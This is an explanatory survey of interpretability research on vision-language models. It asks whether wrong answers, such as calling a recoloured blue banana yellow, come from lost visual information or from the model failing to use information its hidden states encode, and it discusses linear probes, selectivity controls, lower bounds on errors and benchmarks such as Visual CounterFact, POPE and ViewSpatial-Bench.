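# Locating whether a vision-language model's error comes from perception or from reporting

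## What separates an error of perception from an error of reporting?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image along with text and answers in text. People use these models to read documents, describe photographs and interpret medical scans. When a picture shows something unusual, the models often answer with what is usual. For example, a model shown a photograph of a banana recoloured blue may answer "yellow" when asked the banana's colour.

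Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, start from this banana and set two explanations against each other. Under what they call perceptual blindness, the image-processing part of the network fails to capture the blue, and the language part never receives it. Under what they call arbitration failure, the blue arrives and then loses to the strong association between bananas and yellow. Both end in the same word, so choosing between them takes evidence from inside the network. ("Perceives", in this setting, means only that the network carries usable information about the image. It implies no experience.)

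### From pixels to a word

Most open models have three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector of numbers for each one. These vectors are called image features. A projector, also called a connector, converts them into the format the language model takes. The language model then processes them together with the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, the converted patch vectors go into the language model's context just as word vectors do. The positions that hold them are called image tokens.

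Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the whole arrangement as a composition of functions:

VLM(x, σ) = LM( FLAT( CONN(ψ(x)), φ(σ) ) )

Here x is the image and σ is the question. The vision encoder is ψ, the projector is CONN, and φ turns the text into vectors. FLAT puts both sets of vectors in one sequence, which the language model, LM, continues. Projectors differ in how much they compress. In the set-up that Li and colleagues tested, LLaVA's projector takes in 576 patch vectors and outputs 576. Qwen2.5-VL merges every four neighbouring patches into one, which leaves 144, and Idefics2 reduces the same 576 to 64.

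The language model passes the sequence through a stack of decoder layers, 28 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 80 in the 72-billion-parameter version. Each layer produces one vector for every position, called the hidden state. Each layer contains an attention step, which brings information from earlier positions into the current one in proportions called attention weights, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each position's vector separately. The model uses the final hidden state at the last input position, called the answer position, to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, including "blue" and "yellow". These logits determine the first token of the answer.

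Some models depart from this plan. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eleven open models that take in images in eight ways. Fuyu-8B has no vision encoder and projects raw patches straight into the language model. Llama-3.2-Vision keeps the image out of the token sequence and draws on it through separate cross-attention layers. Qwen3-VL follows the three-part plan but also injects features from several encoder layers into later layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine models that do this in three ways. In such a model, blue that is missing from the features that enter the language model first could still come in at a later layer.

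### Five steps at which the colour can go missing

The banana's blue must first reach the image features. Several models shrink every picture before encoding it, LLaVA-1.5 to 336 pixels a side and InstructBLIP to 224, so small details may be lost before the encoder starts. The encoder also captures some kinds of facts better than others. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tests this with rendered traffic scenes that were identical except in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian was present. It uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal states. The probes could detect the presence of an object from the middle layers of the encoder onwards. They did much worse on which way an object faced, and results worsened quickly with distance. A large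 blue banana in the middle of the frame should be an easier case.

Encoders also supply information that is not in the picture. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, turned photographs of 708 kinds of object grey and trained probes to predict each object's typical colour out of ten. They tested the probes on kinds of object absent from the training data. Accuracy reached 41.5% with the encoder CLIP and 43.8% with DINOv2, against 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The features of a grey banana therefore share something with those of grey lemons and daffodils that suggests yellow. A vision-language model's bias towards answering "yellow" may come partly from the encoder, not only from the language model's expectations.

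Next the colour has to pass through the projector. Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after projection, and found that roughly half changed in LLaVA and Idefics2, and nearly 90% in Qwen2.5-VL. But when they used the vectors to retrieve photographs of the same bird species, Qwen2.5-VL's projected vectors did better than the originals, with a correct match among the top five for 26% of queries, up from 12%. Retrieval got worse for the other two models. Because neighbours can change without information being lost, Li and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct each patch's original vector from the projected ones. Patches that it reconstructs poorly may have lost information. In one photograph LLaVA misread the fifth number in a row as "18", and several of the worst-reconstructed patches lay on that number.

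Chen and colleagues report a case that calls for similar caution. In mPLUG-Owl, their probes did poorly at identifying an object from the vision encoder's output, but succeeded with the output of the component that connects the encoder to the language model. The encoder had evidently kept the information in a form that a simple probe could not use.

Inside the language model, the image tokens encode the blue, and attention has to carry that information to the position where the model produces its answer. Vankadaru and DuTell place this transfer between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. The studies they review have conflicting findings about the route. In some tasks the information goes straight from the image tokens to the answer position, and in others it passes through the words of the question. If the transfer fails, the model answers without using the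 blue, even though the network encodes it.

At the answer position the blue meets competition. The usual measure of the contest is the margin, the logit of the answer the image supports minus the logit of the competing answer:

margin = logit("blue") − logit("yellow")

The margin is positive when the answer shown in the image has the higher logit. It can be calculated from published probabilities, because the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed models a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, with the sentence "The wolf is howling at the" to complete. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, it gave "sun" 26% and "moon" 17%, a margin of about 0.4. Gemma 3 gave "sun" 44% and "moon" 0.02%, a margin of about 7.7.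 Both models ranked "sun" above "moon", but a small change in its logits could have reversed LLaVA-NeXT's ranking.

Here "moon" is the language prior, the answer a model favours from training when it gets the question without the image. Vankadaru and DuTell measure the prior's strength as the same difference in logits, computed without the image and signed so that positive values favour the prior. The term describes how researchers measure the expectation and leaves open where in the network it comes from. The grey bananas are a reason to leave that open. The wording of the question and a general tendency to answer "yes" also influence the answer.

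Finally, the model has to name the colour. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2025) asked models to name plain squares in 957 colours. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". On 111 textbook examples of the basic colours, the models agreed with human naming 83% to 100% of the time. On a fuller set of 330 colours, including pale and in-between shades, agreement with standard models of human colour naming fell to between 64% and 83%. Changing the language model also changed the names, separately from any change in visual processing. A disagreement over names can easily look like a failure to see. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) asked three models about the colours of recoloured objects. The models were right more than 80% of the time,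 and the remaining errors were typically differences over names, such as gold versus orange or yellow.

### The definitions, and the evidence each one needs

A model's wrong answer is a perception error if the visual information it needed is missing or wrong in its internal states. It is a reporting error if the internal states represent that information correctly. An override is a reporting error in which a competing influence, such as an expectation, outweighs the correct visual information.

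The model therefore makes a perception error if the information that the object is blue is lost in the encoder or the projector. It makes a reporting error if that information stays in the image tokens and never reaches the answer position, or if it gets there but the model outputs the wrong color name. Neither of these reporting errors is an override, which occurs only when signals for both blue and yellow compete to determine the answer and the yellow signal is stronger.

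Suppose a model shown a blue banana answers "yellow". If no probe can distinguish the model's internal states for this banana from its states for a yellow one, that would suggest a perception error. Replacing the image-token states with those from a run on an ordinary yellow banana should also leave the logit of "blue" unchanged. A perception error is hard to prove, because a probe may be too weak to detect a difference that exists. Theodoridis and colleagues state that by "absent" information they mean only information that a linear probe, the simplest kind, cannot find.

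Suppose a model answers "yellow" when the image shows a blue object. If this is a reporting error, a probe should read "blue" from the model's internal states on that same image, and replacing those states should lower the logit of "blue". To show that an expectation of yellow overrode the visual information, researchers also need to find both colours among the likely answers at the answer position, with "yellow" ahead, and the answer should change when they weaken the expectation without changing the image. Correct visual information is often present when a model answers wrongly, but it is harder to establish whether that information had any effect, and many errors fit neither the perception nor the reporting label.

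The literature has no settled vocabulary for these errors. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues use "arbitration failure" to mean something close to override. Theodoridis and colleagues contrast perceptual failure with cognitive failure, in which the information is present but the model does not connect it properly with language. Cognitive failure is a broader category and covers most of what counts here as a reporting error.

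Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, prefer three stages, which they test by replacing the image with a black rectangle. They ask whether the model registers the change, whether the change alters the probabilities of its next words, and whether the model then declines to answer or makes something up. The second question is a useful addition because a network can register a difference that has almost no effect on its output. The test is narrow, as Hong and Quan acknowledge, because a model that registers a missing picture may still be unable to register the colour of a banana.

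### What the answer alone leaves open

A model with no information about the blue banana's colour would probably answer "yellow", because that is the best guess for a banana. A model that represented the blue but whose expectation overrode it would probably give the same answer. Since a perception failure and a reporting failure both predict errors that follow expectation, counting those errors cannot distinguish between them.

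*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) contains 554 pairs of images, each with one ordinary image and one in which the number of parts has been altered, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones, where people scored 97.5%. On the altered images, the models gave the normal count 39.1% of the time and another wrong number only 11.4% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that poor counting would have scattered the errors across different numbers, so the models must be relying on prior knowledge. They are surely right about that, but a model whose image features had lost the extra ears would also answer "two", so they go on to examine the models' internal states.

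Careful controls can make behavioural evidence more informative. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used classic optical illusions, altered versions in which the correct answer reverses, and matched controls without the parts that cause the illusion. They counted an image as correct only if the model answered two opposite phrasings of the question correctly. GPT-5, a 2025 model, fell from 91.7% on the classic illusions to 4.5% on the altered ones, and from 96.6% to 52.2% on the controls. The drop was about twice as large with the illusion present, which Sun and colleagues interpret as memory overriding the image. For the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the drop with the illusion was only 0.13 times the drop without it, and they suspect limits in its visual processing. The same failure to change an answer may therefore have different causes in different models. These diagnoses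 are still inferred from outputs, and GPT-5's 44-point drop on the controls suggests that memory was not its only problem.

Outside researchers have little evidence about commercial models beyond their behaviour. Vankadaru and DuTell ran the behavioural half of their study on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but examined hidden states only in open models.

The cause matters because each one needs a different repair. If the encoder loses the blue, the model needs a better encoder or a sharper input. If the projector garbles it, the connection between the encoder and the language model needs work. If the model answers "yellow" despite having good information, the repair belongs in later training, which shapes how a model answers. Hong and Quan match causes to repairs in much the same way, and complain that scoring answers only as right or wrong leaves the choice of repair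 to guesswork.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models counted animals' legs almost perfectly in a test without misleading expectations, but scored 0% on pictures of animals with an extra leg. After further training on simple computer-drawn animals, the smaller model scored between 23% and 35% on these pictures, depending on the training method, and the larger one scored about 22%. Scores on other kinds of altered object improved less, and less consistently. The models could evidently count legs, so at least part of the fault probably lay in how they handled familiar animals. But most of the errors remained after the training, and the scores don't show what caused them.

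### The test sets

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from four image collections. Visual CounterFact, by Golovanevsky and colleagues, contains 575 objects in the wrong colour and 877 pictures with the usual size relation reversed, each with an unaltered counterpart. To recolour an object, they changed only its hue and kept its texture and shading. The set pairs the question "What color is this strawberry?" with "What color are most strawberries?" The correct answer to the second question is "red", even when the strawberry in the picture is blue.

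The howling wolf example comes from WHOOPS-AHA, which pairs 500 implausible scenes with sentences that invite an ordinary ending. An item tests an expectation only if the model has that expectation, so Vankadaru and DuTell keep only the items for which each model favors the ordinary ending without the image. This leaves 391 to 425 items, depending on the model.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a benchmark in which models count or identify things in seven kinds of altered pictures, including dogs with five legs and Adidas logos with four stripes. Five leading models from early 2025 scored 100% on unaltered pictures and averaged 17% on the altered ones. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

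POPE is an older and simpler benchmark. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) ask models whether a given object is in a picture, and the correct answer is "no" half the time. They choose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. For example, they may ask about a chair when the picture shows a dining table but no chair. When the absent objects were chosen at random, mPLUG-Owl, a model of the time, answered "yes" to 96% of the questions. Many of its wrong answers may have had little to do with either perception or associations between objects.

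## Can a probe show that the model registered the right thing?

When a model says a blue banana is yellow, a probe can test whether the model's internal states still encoded the color blue. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. Finding the color with a probe doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose the fact of interest is an object's colour. Researchers run the model on a few thousand pictures of coloured objects and save one hidden state for each picture, always from the same layer and position. They label each hidden state with the colour in the picture, whatever the model answered. Then they fit a logistic regression, which gives every colour c a list of weights w_c and an offset b_c, and converts a hidden state h into probabilities:

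P(c | h) = exp(w_c · h + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

The sum runs over all the colours k. Fitting means choosing the weights and offsets that give the true labels the highest probability. The probe is linear because each colour's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes hidden states of 2,048 numbers, and first rescales the numbers so that each has the same spread. Without that step, the overall size of the hidden states influences the fit more than their content does. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on pictures that they kept out of the fitting.

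If every banana in the training pictures is yellow, the regression can score well by recognising bananas, and it will then output "yellow" for the blue banana too. The remedy is to show each kind of object in many colours, or to test on kinds that the training set lacks, as Chen and colleagues did with their grey photographs.

How well a probe does also depends on what it is trained to predict. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) trained some probes to identify the items in a problem's correct solution and others to predict whether the model's answer would be right. The probes for solution items did better. A model's states can therefore contain parts of a solution without giving much sign of whether the model will answer correctly.

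### Where the probe reads

A probe on the vision encoder's output tests whether the image features contain the blue, and a probe on the projector's output tests whether the blue enters the language model. Probes on the image tokens in later layers test whether it is still present there. In most current models, the image comes before the question and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the image tokens' hidden states are the same whatever the question is. The answer position comes after both. A probe that succeeds there shows that the information reached that position, although in late layers it may be picking up the answer the model is about to give.

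If probe accuracy is high at one place in the model and low at the next, the information may have been lost in between. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, probes could predict which of two rendered objects was closer from the objects' image tokens, but were generally near chance at the answer position. This suggests that the information wasn't transferred to that position inside the language model.

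A drop can also come from the probe. Most studies average the image tokens into one vector before fitting the probe, which can obscure a detail that occupies only a few patches. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five attributes that a model named correctly at least 93% of the time, while the best of three linear readouts reached at most 67%. Three of the five concerned a part of a person, such as the hair, so averaging may have diluted the information about them. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) concludes more generally that a failed probe on averaged features does not prove that the original patch vectors lack the information.

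### Accuracy on the wrong answers

Classifying a model's errors as perception or reporting errors requires the probe's accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Researchers often compare the probe's accuracy with the model's over a whole test set instead, which can mislead. For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions correctly, a probe could get the same 900 right and guess on the other 100, getting 50 right. The probe's accuracy would be 95%, five points above the model's, even though it did no better than chance on the questions the model got wrong.

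The overall scores do set a minimum for that figure. Let A be the probe's accuracy, a the share of questions the model answers correctly, r the probe's accuracy on those questions and w its accuracy on the rest. Then

A = a · r + (1 − a) · w

Since r cannot exceed 1, w must be at least (A − a) / (1 − a). In the invented example the minimum is 50%, the same as guessing. If the model had been right only 60% of the time and the probe still 95%, the minimum would be 87.5%, so the right answer would have been readable inside the network for most of the errors.

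It is better to test the errors directly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) did this in a text-only task, training a probe only on trials where a language model chose the wrong value from several competing ones. The probe recovered the right value from the final layer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. A model can evidently give the wrong answer while the right one is recoverable from its final layer, even when the task involves no image.

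### From the encoder to the written answer

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) compared probes trained on averaged vectors from the encoder, the projector and the output of the language decoder with the model's written answers to multiple-choice questions. Three of the seven models studied, including CLIP, have no language decoder, so the full comparison covers only BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The tasks were to recognise ordinary objects, tell apart 15 dog breeds or 15 bird species, count up to four objects, and say whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another.

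These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, in per cent. The last column shows the formula above applied to the encoder probe, assuming the probe and model were tested on the same pictures.

| Task | Encoder probe | Projector probe | Decoder probe | Written answer | Encoder probe on the model's errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects (Pascal VOC) | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 54 |
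| Dog breeds | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 86 |
| Bird species | 90.0 | 85.0 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 88 |
| Counting | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 70 |
| Spatial relations | 49.8 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 20 |

For breeds and species, the models lose little accuracy at the projector, and most of the loss occurs in the language model. Chandhok and colleagues report that, across the models, accuracy drops at the response stage by at least 45 points for these two tasks, at least 14 for counting, and at least 5 on average for ordinary objects. To check the method, they refitted LLaVA-NeXT's probes with randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy on dog breeds fell to about 5%. This check does little to show that the original probes were sound, because a fall was to be expected when no rule links the shuffled labels to new pictures.

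Limited training on breed names explains the large drop for dogs. A probe learns from its labels which differences between the dogs go with which name. The model had to learn the names in training, and only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds. The features may well separate a papillon from a chihuahua in a network that has hardly learned to connect that difference with the words. By the definitions used here, that is a reporting error but not an override. A larger language model helped somewhat. LLaVA-NeXT, with 34 billion parameters, named 49.4% of the dogs correctly, while the encoder probe stayed at about 91%.

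InstructBLIP lost accuracy at a later point. On Pascal VOC, its decoder probe scored 95.0% and its written answers 70.0%, so the object was still readable at the decoder's output. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the failure to weaker training in following instructions. They also removed the backgrounds from another set of photographs. This raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the encoder and projector probes, but by only 4 to 5 points for the responses.

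The pattern reverses for spatial relations, at least in LLaVA-1.5. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the encoder probe scored 50.5% and the model's answers scored 74.0%. The encoder's features must have contained the information that raised the answers to 74%, because LLaVA-1.5 receives the picture only through the encoder, and Vicuna, the language model it is built on, scored 25.6% without the picture. The probe probably missed this information because averaging all the patches removes much of the evidence about where things are. Chandhok and colleagues, who report these scores, conclude instead that the encoder loses information about arrangement.

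### Readouts that need no training

A trained probe can learn something the model never did, as with the dog breeds. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in five of their six tasks by using readouts that needed no training. Only judging depth required a trained one. In one task, a model sees a dot on one picture and four lettered dots on another, and must choose the letter that marks the same point. The untrained readout compares the encoder's vector for the patch under the first dot with the vectors for the patches under the other four, and picks the most similar.

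Fu and colleagues paired four frozen encoders with the same language model, Vicuna. On matching points between two views of a scene, the readout from the encoder DINOv2 was right 81.9% of the time. The complete model was right 17.0% of the time, below both the 25% expected from guessing and the 25.1% it scored with a blank image in place of the pictures. By the formula above, the readout was right on at least 78% of the items that the model failed. On judging which of two paintings matches a third in style, the readout from CLIP scored 76.1%, the complete model 53.8%, and the model with a blank image 43.9%. The readout did better than the complete model in every task and with every encoder.

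DINOv2 gave the best readout on five of the six tasks, but the model built on it was not the best on any of them. If the encoder were the main limit, better features should have produced better answers. The readouts also remained good through the projector and most of the language model's layers, though they fell sharply in the last layer on two tasks.

The readout has an advantage over the model because the researchers tell it where the dots are. The model has to find them, read the letters and then make the comparison. Its image tokens contain the information needed for the right answer, but the network may never work out that B is the matching point. In that case, "reporting error" is an awkward name for the failure, since the model had no result to report.

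### The gap in document images

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, compared probes with the models' answers on four kinds of yes/no question, mostly about words, page layouts and charts. They probed every layer of three models with 13 to 32 billion parameters. To get hard questions, they kept only those that a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had answered wrongly, which removed 78% of the candidates. The formula is again useful because they selected questions by the smaller model's errors, not those of the models they probed. The percentages below are for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with the probe at the answer position in the probe's best layer.

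| Question | Model's answers | Best probe | Probe on the model's errors, at least | Answers after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the background black? | 68.0 | 92.8 | 77 | 92.3 |
| Is the text in the image "Spencerlan"? | 54.4 | 79.8 | 56 | 68.1 |
| Is the red boxed region a title? | 66.5 | 92.9 | 79 | 83.4 |
| Is Pale Green the minimum? | 63.3 | 70.5 | 19 | 66.5 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On backgrounds and page layout, the probe could read the right answer for most of the questions that the model got wrong. For charts, the totals are compatible with a probe that did no better than chance on the model's errors, so the seven-point gap there is almost no evidence of what caused those errors.

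Part of the gap arises because the probes learned from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task, while the model had only its instructions. When Kawasaki and colleagues trained all the language model's layers on each task, with the encoder and projector frozen, its score on questions about colours and shapes rose from 68.0% to 92.3%, so the information needed for those answers was already reaching the language model. Training selected layers often worked better. For these questions, training the middle layers and then the lower ones raised the score to 95.6%, within 2.5 points of the probe.

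Kawasaki and colleagues also found that probes on the averaged image tokens mostly stayed near 50%. They suggest this may be because averaging dilutes local detail and because the image comes before the question. The second reason may be enough by itself. For the same white background, the correct answer is "no" if the question is about black and "yes" if it is about white, but the image tokens are identical in both cases. A probe for the yes/no answer must therefore fail, however clearly those tokens encode white. A probe for the colour would properly test whether they encode it.

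### How many errors had the evidence inside?

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) give the most direct estimate so far of how often a model has the evidence for the correct answer but doesn't use it. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, and analysed only the wrong answers. For each error, one probe tested whether the image tokens on the object supported the correct value, and another tested whether the model had located the object. LLaVA passed both tests on 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen on 70.0%.

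For the first probe, Veikherman and colleagues apply the model's output layer to each image token on the object. This ranks the whole vocabulary, and they record the share of competing colour words that rank below the correct one. They average this share over the object's tokens at every layer and fit a logistic regression to the averages. On colour, this separated correct from incorrect values slightly better than an ordinary linear probe did.

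Any probe makes mistakes, so they also derive a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors with the evidence present. Among the remaining errors, the probe should usually find nothing, which gives

P(nothing found) ≥ (1 − μ) · P(nothing found | evidence missing)

Nobody can observe the last term. Veikherman and colleagues replace it with the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they add noise to the object, and assume that this rate is no higher than the true one. Rearranging gives

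μ ≥ 1 − P(nothing found) / P(nothing found after noise)

The resulting minimum is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

This assumption may not hold, because noise hides both an object's identity and its colour, whereas a network may lose the colour and still register a banana. In ordinary photographs, an object's true colour is often its usual one, and image features can suggest that colour even when the picture is grey. The probe could then find "evidence" that did not come from the picture, which would make the bound too high. The ranking score can also be high when the image tokens favour the wrong colour. For example, a red traffic light's image tokens could rank "green" first and "red" second, and "red" would still beat about nine-tenths of the competing words. Some errors counted as unused evidence may be of this kind.

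Still, the division helps predict which errors can be corrected. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the object, they corrected 25.2% of the errors with evidence and 12% of those without.

Altered pictures are a stricter test because the object's identity suggests the wrong answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined errors on VLMBias in which Qwen models gave the familiar count. A nonlinear probe favoured the true count at one or more reliable middle layers in 49.8% of these cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those shares are lower than those for ordinary photographs, even though the probe had to succeed at only one such layer.

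### How much of the loss belongs to the language model?

Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, giving each 16.7 million adjustable parameters and the same 5,000 examples per task. Training the language model brought the largest gains on most tasks. Adjusting only the prompt, by adding up to ten learned vectors, helped very little, so poor wording was probably not the main problem. Together with the results on document images, this is good evidence that the language model often fails to use information it receives. It is weaker evidence about which step fails, since training may have taught the model a comparison it could not make before.

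The claim may not hold for newer models. *Response Wide Shut?* and *Hidden in plain sight* tested models that are now old, and the newer of the two models in *Encoded but Unused* had the smaller share of unused evidence. *Encoded but Unused* also covers only colour, material and shape, which are often clear from an object's surface or outline. Theodoridis and colleagues' probes did poorly at recovering the direction an object faces from the encoder, so a better encoder may still be the right fix for errors about direction.

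The language model can also compensate for weak image features. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) switched off parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP, so that the image features contained less context from the rest of the picture. The language decoder largely recovered the lost performance. A low score for an encoder probe may therefore mean only that more of the visual processing is left to the language model.

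## When does decodable information count as something the model uses?

Suppose a probe reads "blue" from a model's hidden states while the model answers "yellow". It is tempting to conclude that the model knew the banana was blue. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The probe succeeds because of what the hidden states contain, and not because of what it learned from its labels.
2. The information came from the picture, and not from the question or a default guess.
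3. It is information about colour, and not about something that usually goes with colour.
4. The information affects the model's answer.

If only the last premise fails, the mistake is still a reporting error, though not an override.

### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn from its labels alone. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they built a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets one random tag and keeps it in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then computed

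selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the nonlinear one could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. The random-tag control is therefore most necessary for nonlinear probes, like those that *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* used to read counts.

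For coloured objects, the matching control would give each kind of object a random colour label, whatever the pictures show. It might label every banana "green" and every strawberry "grey". A probe that does well on these labels is recognising objects.

High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but low selectivity doesn't show that the probe memorised, since hidden states can contain both an object's colour and its identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the control only works if the random labels cannot be recovered from the hidden states, yet those states contain the word's identity. Its own probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, while the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes on the same hidden states, but no particular value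 guarantees that a result is valid.

### Did the information come from the picture?

A probe can pass that test without getting its answer from the colour in the picture. Chen and colleagues found that probes could often predict a grey object's usual colour. When they ran blank images through the models, the probes did little better than always naming the most common colour, so they did depend on the picture. But the grey photographs contained no colour, so the probes must have relied on shape and texture, which blank images alone would not have revealed.

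Different replacements therefore test different things:

| Replacement image | What it takes away | What it means if the probe still names the colour |
|---|---|---|
| The same photograph in grey | Colour, but not the object | The probe can infer the colour from the object |
| A blank of the same size | The whole picture | The question or a default is enough |
| A real photograph from another question | The match between picture and question | As for the blank, with no unusual input to blame |

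A probe fitted on ordinary photographs may fail on blank replacement images because their hidden states differ from its training data. Fitting a second probe on the states from the replacement images is safer. The second probe's accuracy shows how well a probe can do without the real picture, and only the first probe's advantage over it can be attributed to visual information.

### Spatial directions with the image removed

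The same replacements can test a model's answers. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 1,047 questions from ViewSpatial-Bench about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, and reduced each to two choices, such as "left" or "right". They fitted linear probes at the answer position of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then compared the model's answers on the real images with its answers on a blank grey image.

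They sort the results into three classes. Answers are grounded if accuracy is high with the image and falls to chance without it, prior-driven if accuracy is the same either way, and inverted if accuracy is below chance with the image and returns towards chance without it. In the table, the probe column gives ordinary accuracy. The answer columns give balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

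| Choice | Questions | Best probe | Answers, real image | Answers, grey blank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 518 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 50.7 | Grounded |
| Above or below | 376 | 94.1 | 69.8 | 70.3 | Prior-driven |
| Front or back | 153 | 77.2 | 31.6 | 46.3 | Inverted |

The probe did best on above-below questions, where the image made no difference to the model's answers. When Liao and colleagues amplified the vertical signal in five of the model's layers, ordinary accuracy on those questions rose from 59% to 79%, while left-right answers barely changed. But the gain was almost as large with a blank image (19 points) as with the real one (21 points), so it is weak evidence that amplification recovered hidden knowledge of the image.

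To rule out an odd reaction to blank images, they also tried black images, noise, scrambled patches and real pictures from other questions on the same axis. With a wrong picture, accuracy on left and right fell to 50.7%, while accuracy on above and below stayed at 68.6%. Scrambling lowered accuracy on above and below to 60.5%, so those answers may have depended partly on the image.

This is strong evidence about the answers but weaker evidence about the probe, which Liao and colleagues did not refit on blank images. They conclude that the probe was detecting a built-in preference for "above", but a fixed preference would be the same for every question. Always choosing "below" would have been right 69% of the time, so a probe that scores 94% must use something that varies between questions.

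The probe may be relying on the names of the objects, since a lamp is more likely than a rug to be above a table. The model's 70% score on grey blanks suggests that the wording does help. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 94.6% on above and below, and Liao and colleagues class those answers as prior-driven too, which would mean that the wording is nearly enough to answer the questions. Alternatively, the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have contained the direction from the picture without the model using it. A second probe, fitted on the grey-blank states, would help to decide between these explanations. If it also scored about 94%, the wording would be enough. If it scored much lower, the difference would be visual information, and many of the wrong answers would be reporting errors.

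Liao and colleagues repeated the tests on 13 more models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and report the same pattern in every capable one. By their figures, 11 of the 14 models did better than chance on left and right. The inversion is less general, with six models scoring below chance on front and back, where guessing on about 150 questions would usually score between 42% and 58%.

The classes also depend on the kind of question. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% on whether one object was on or under another in photographs from another benchmark, What'sUp, and 47.6% when given the wrong picture. The model can therefore use at least some visual information about vertical position, and the prior-driven class describes only its answers to one set of questions.

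### Is the probe reading something that goes with the fact?

An object's colour often correlates with its kind, so a colour probe could be detecting the kind instead. Testing the probe only on bananas of many colours holds the kind fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does the equivalent in text. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of reasoning into another run will correct the answer. Copying works more often for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and fitted control probes to them. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random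 negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

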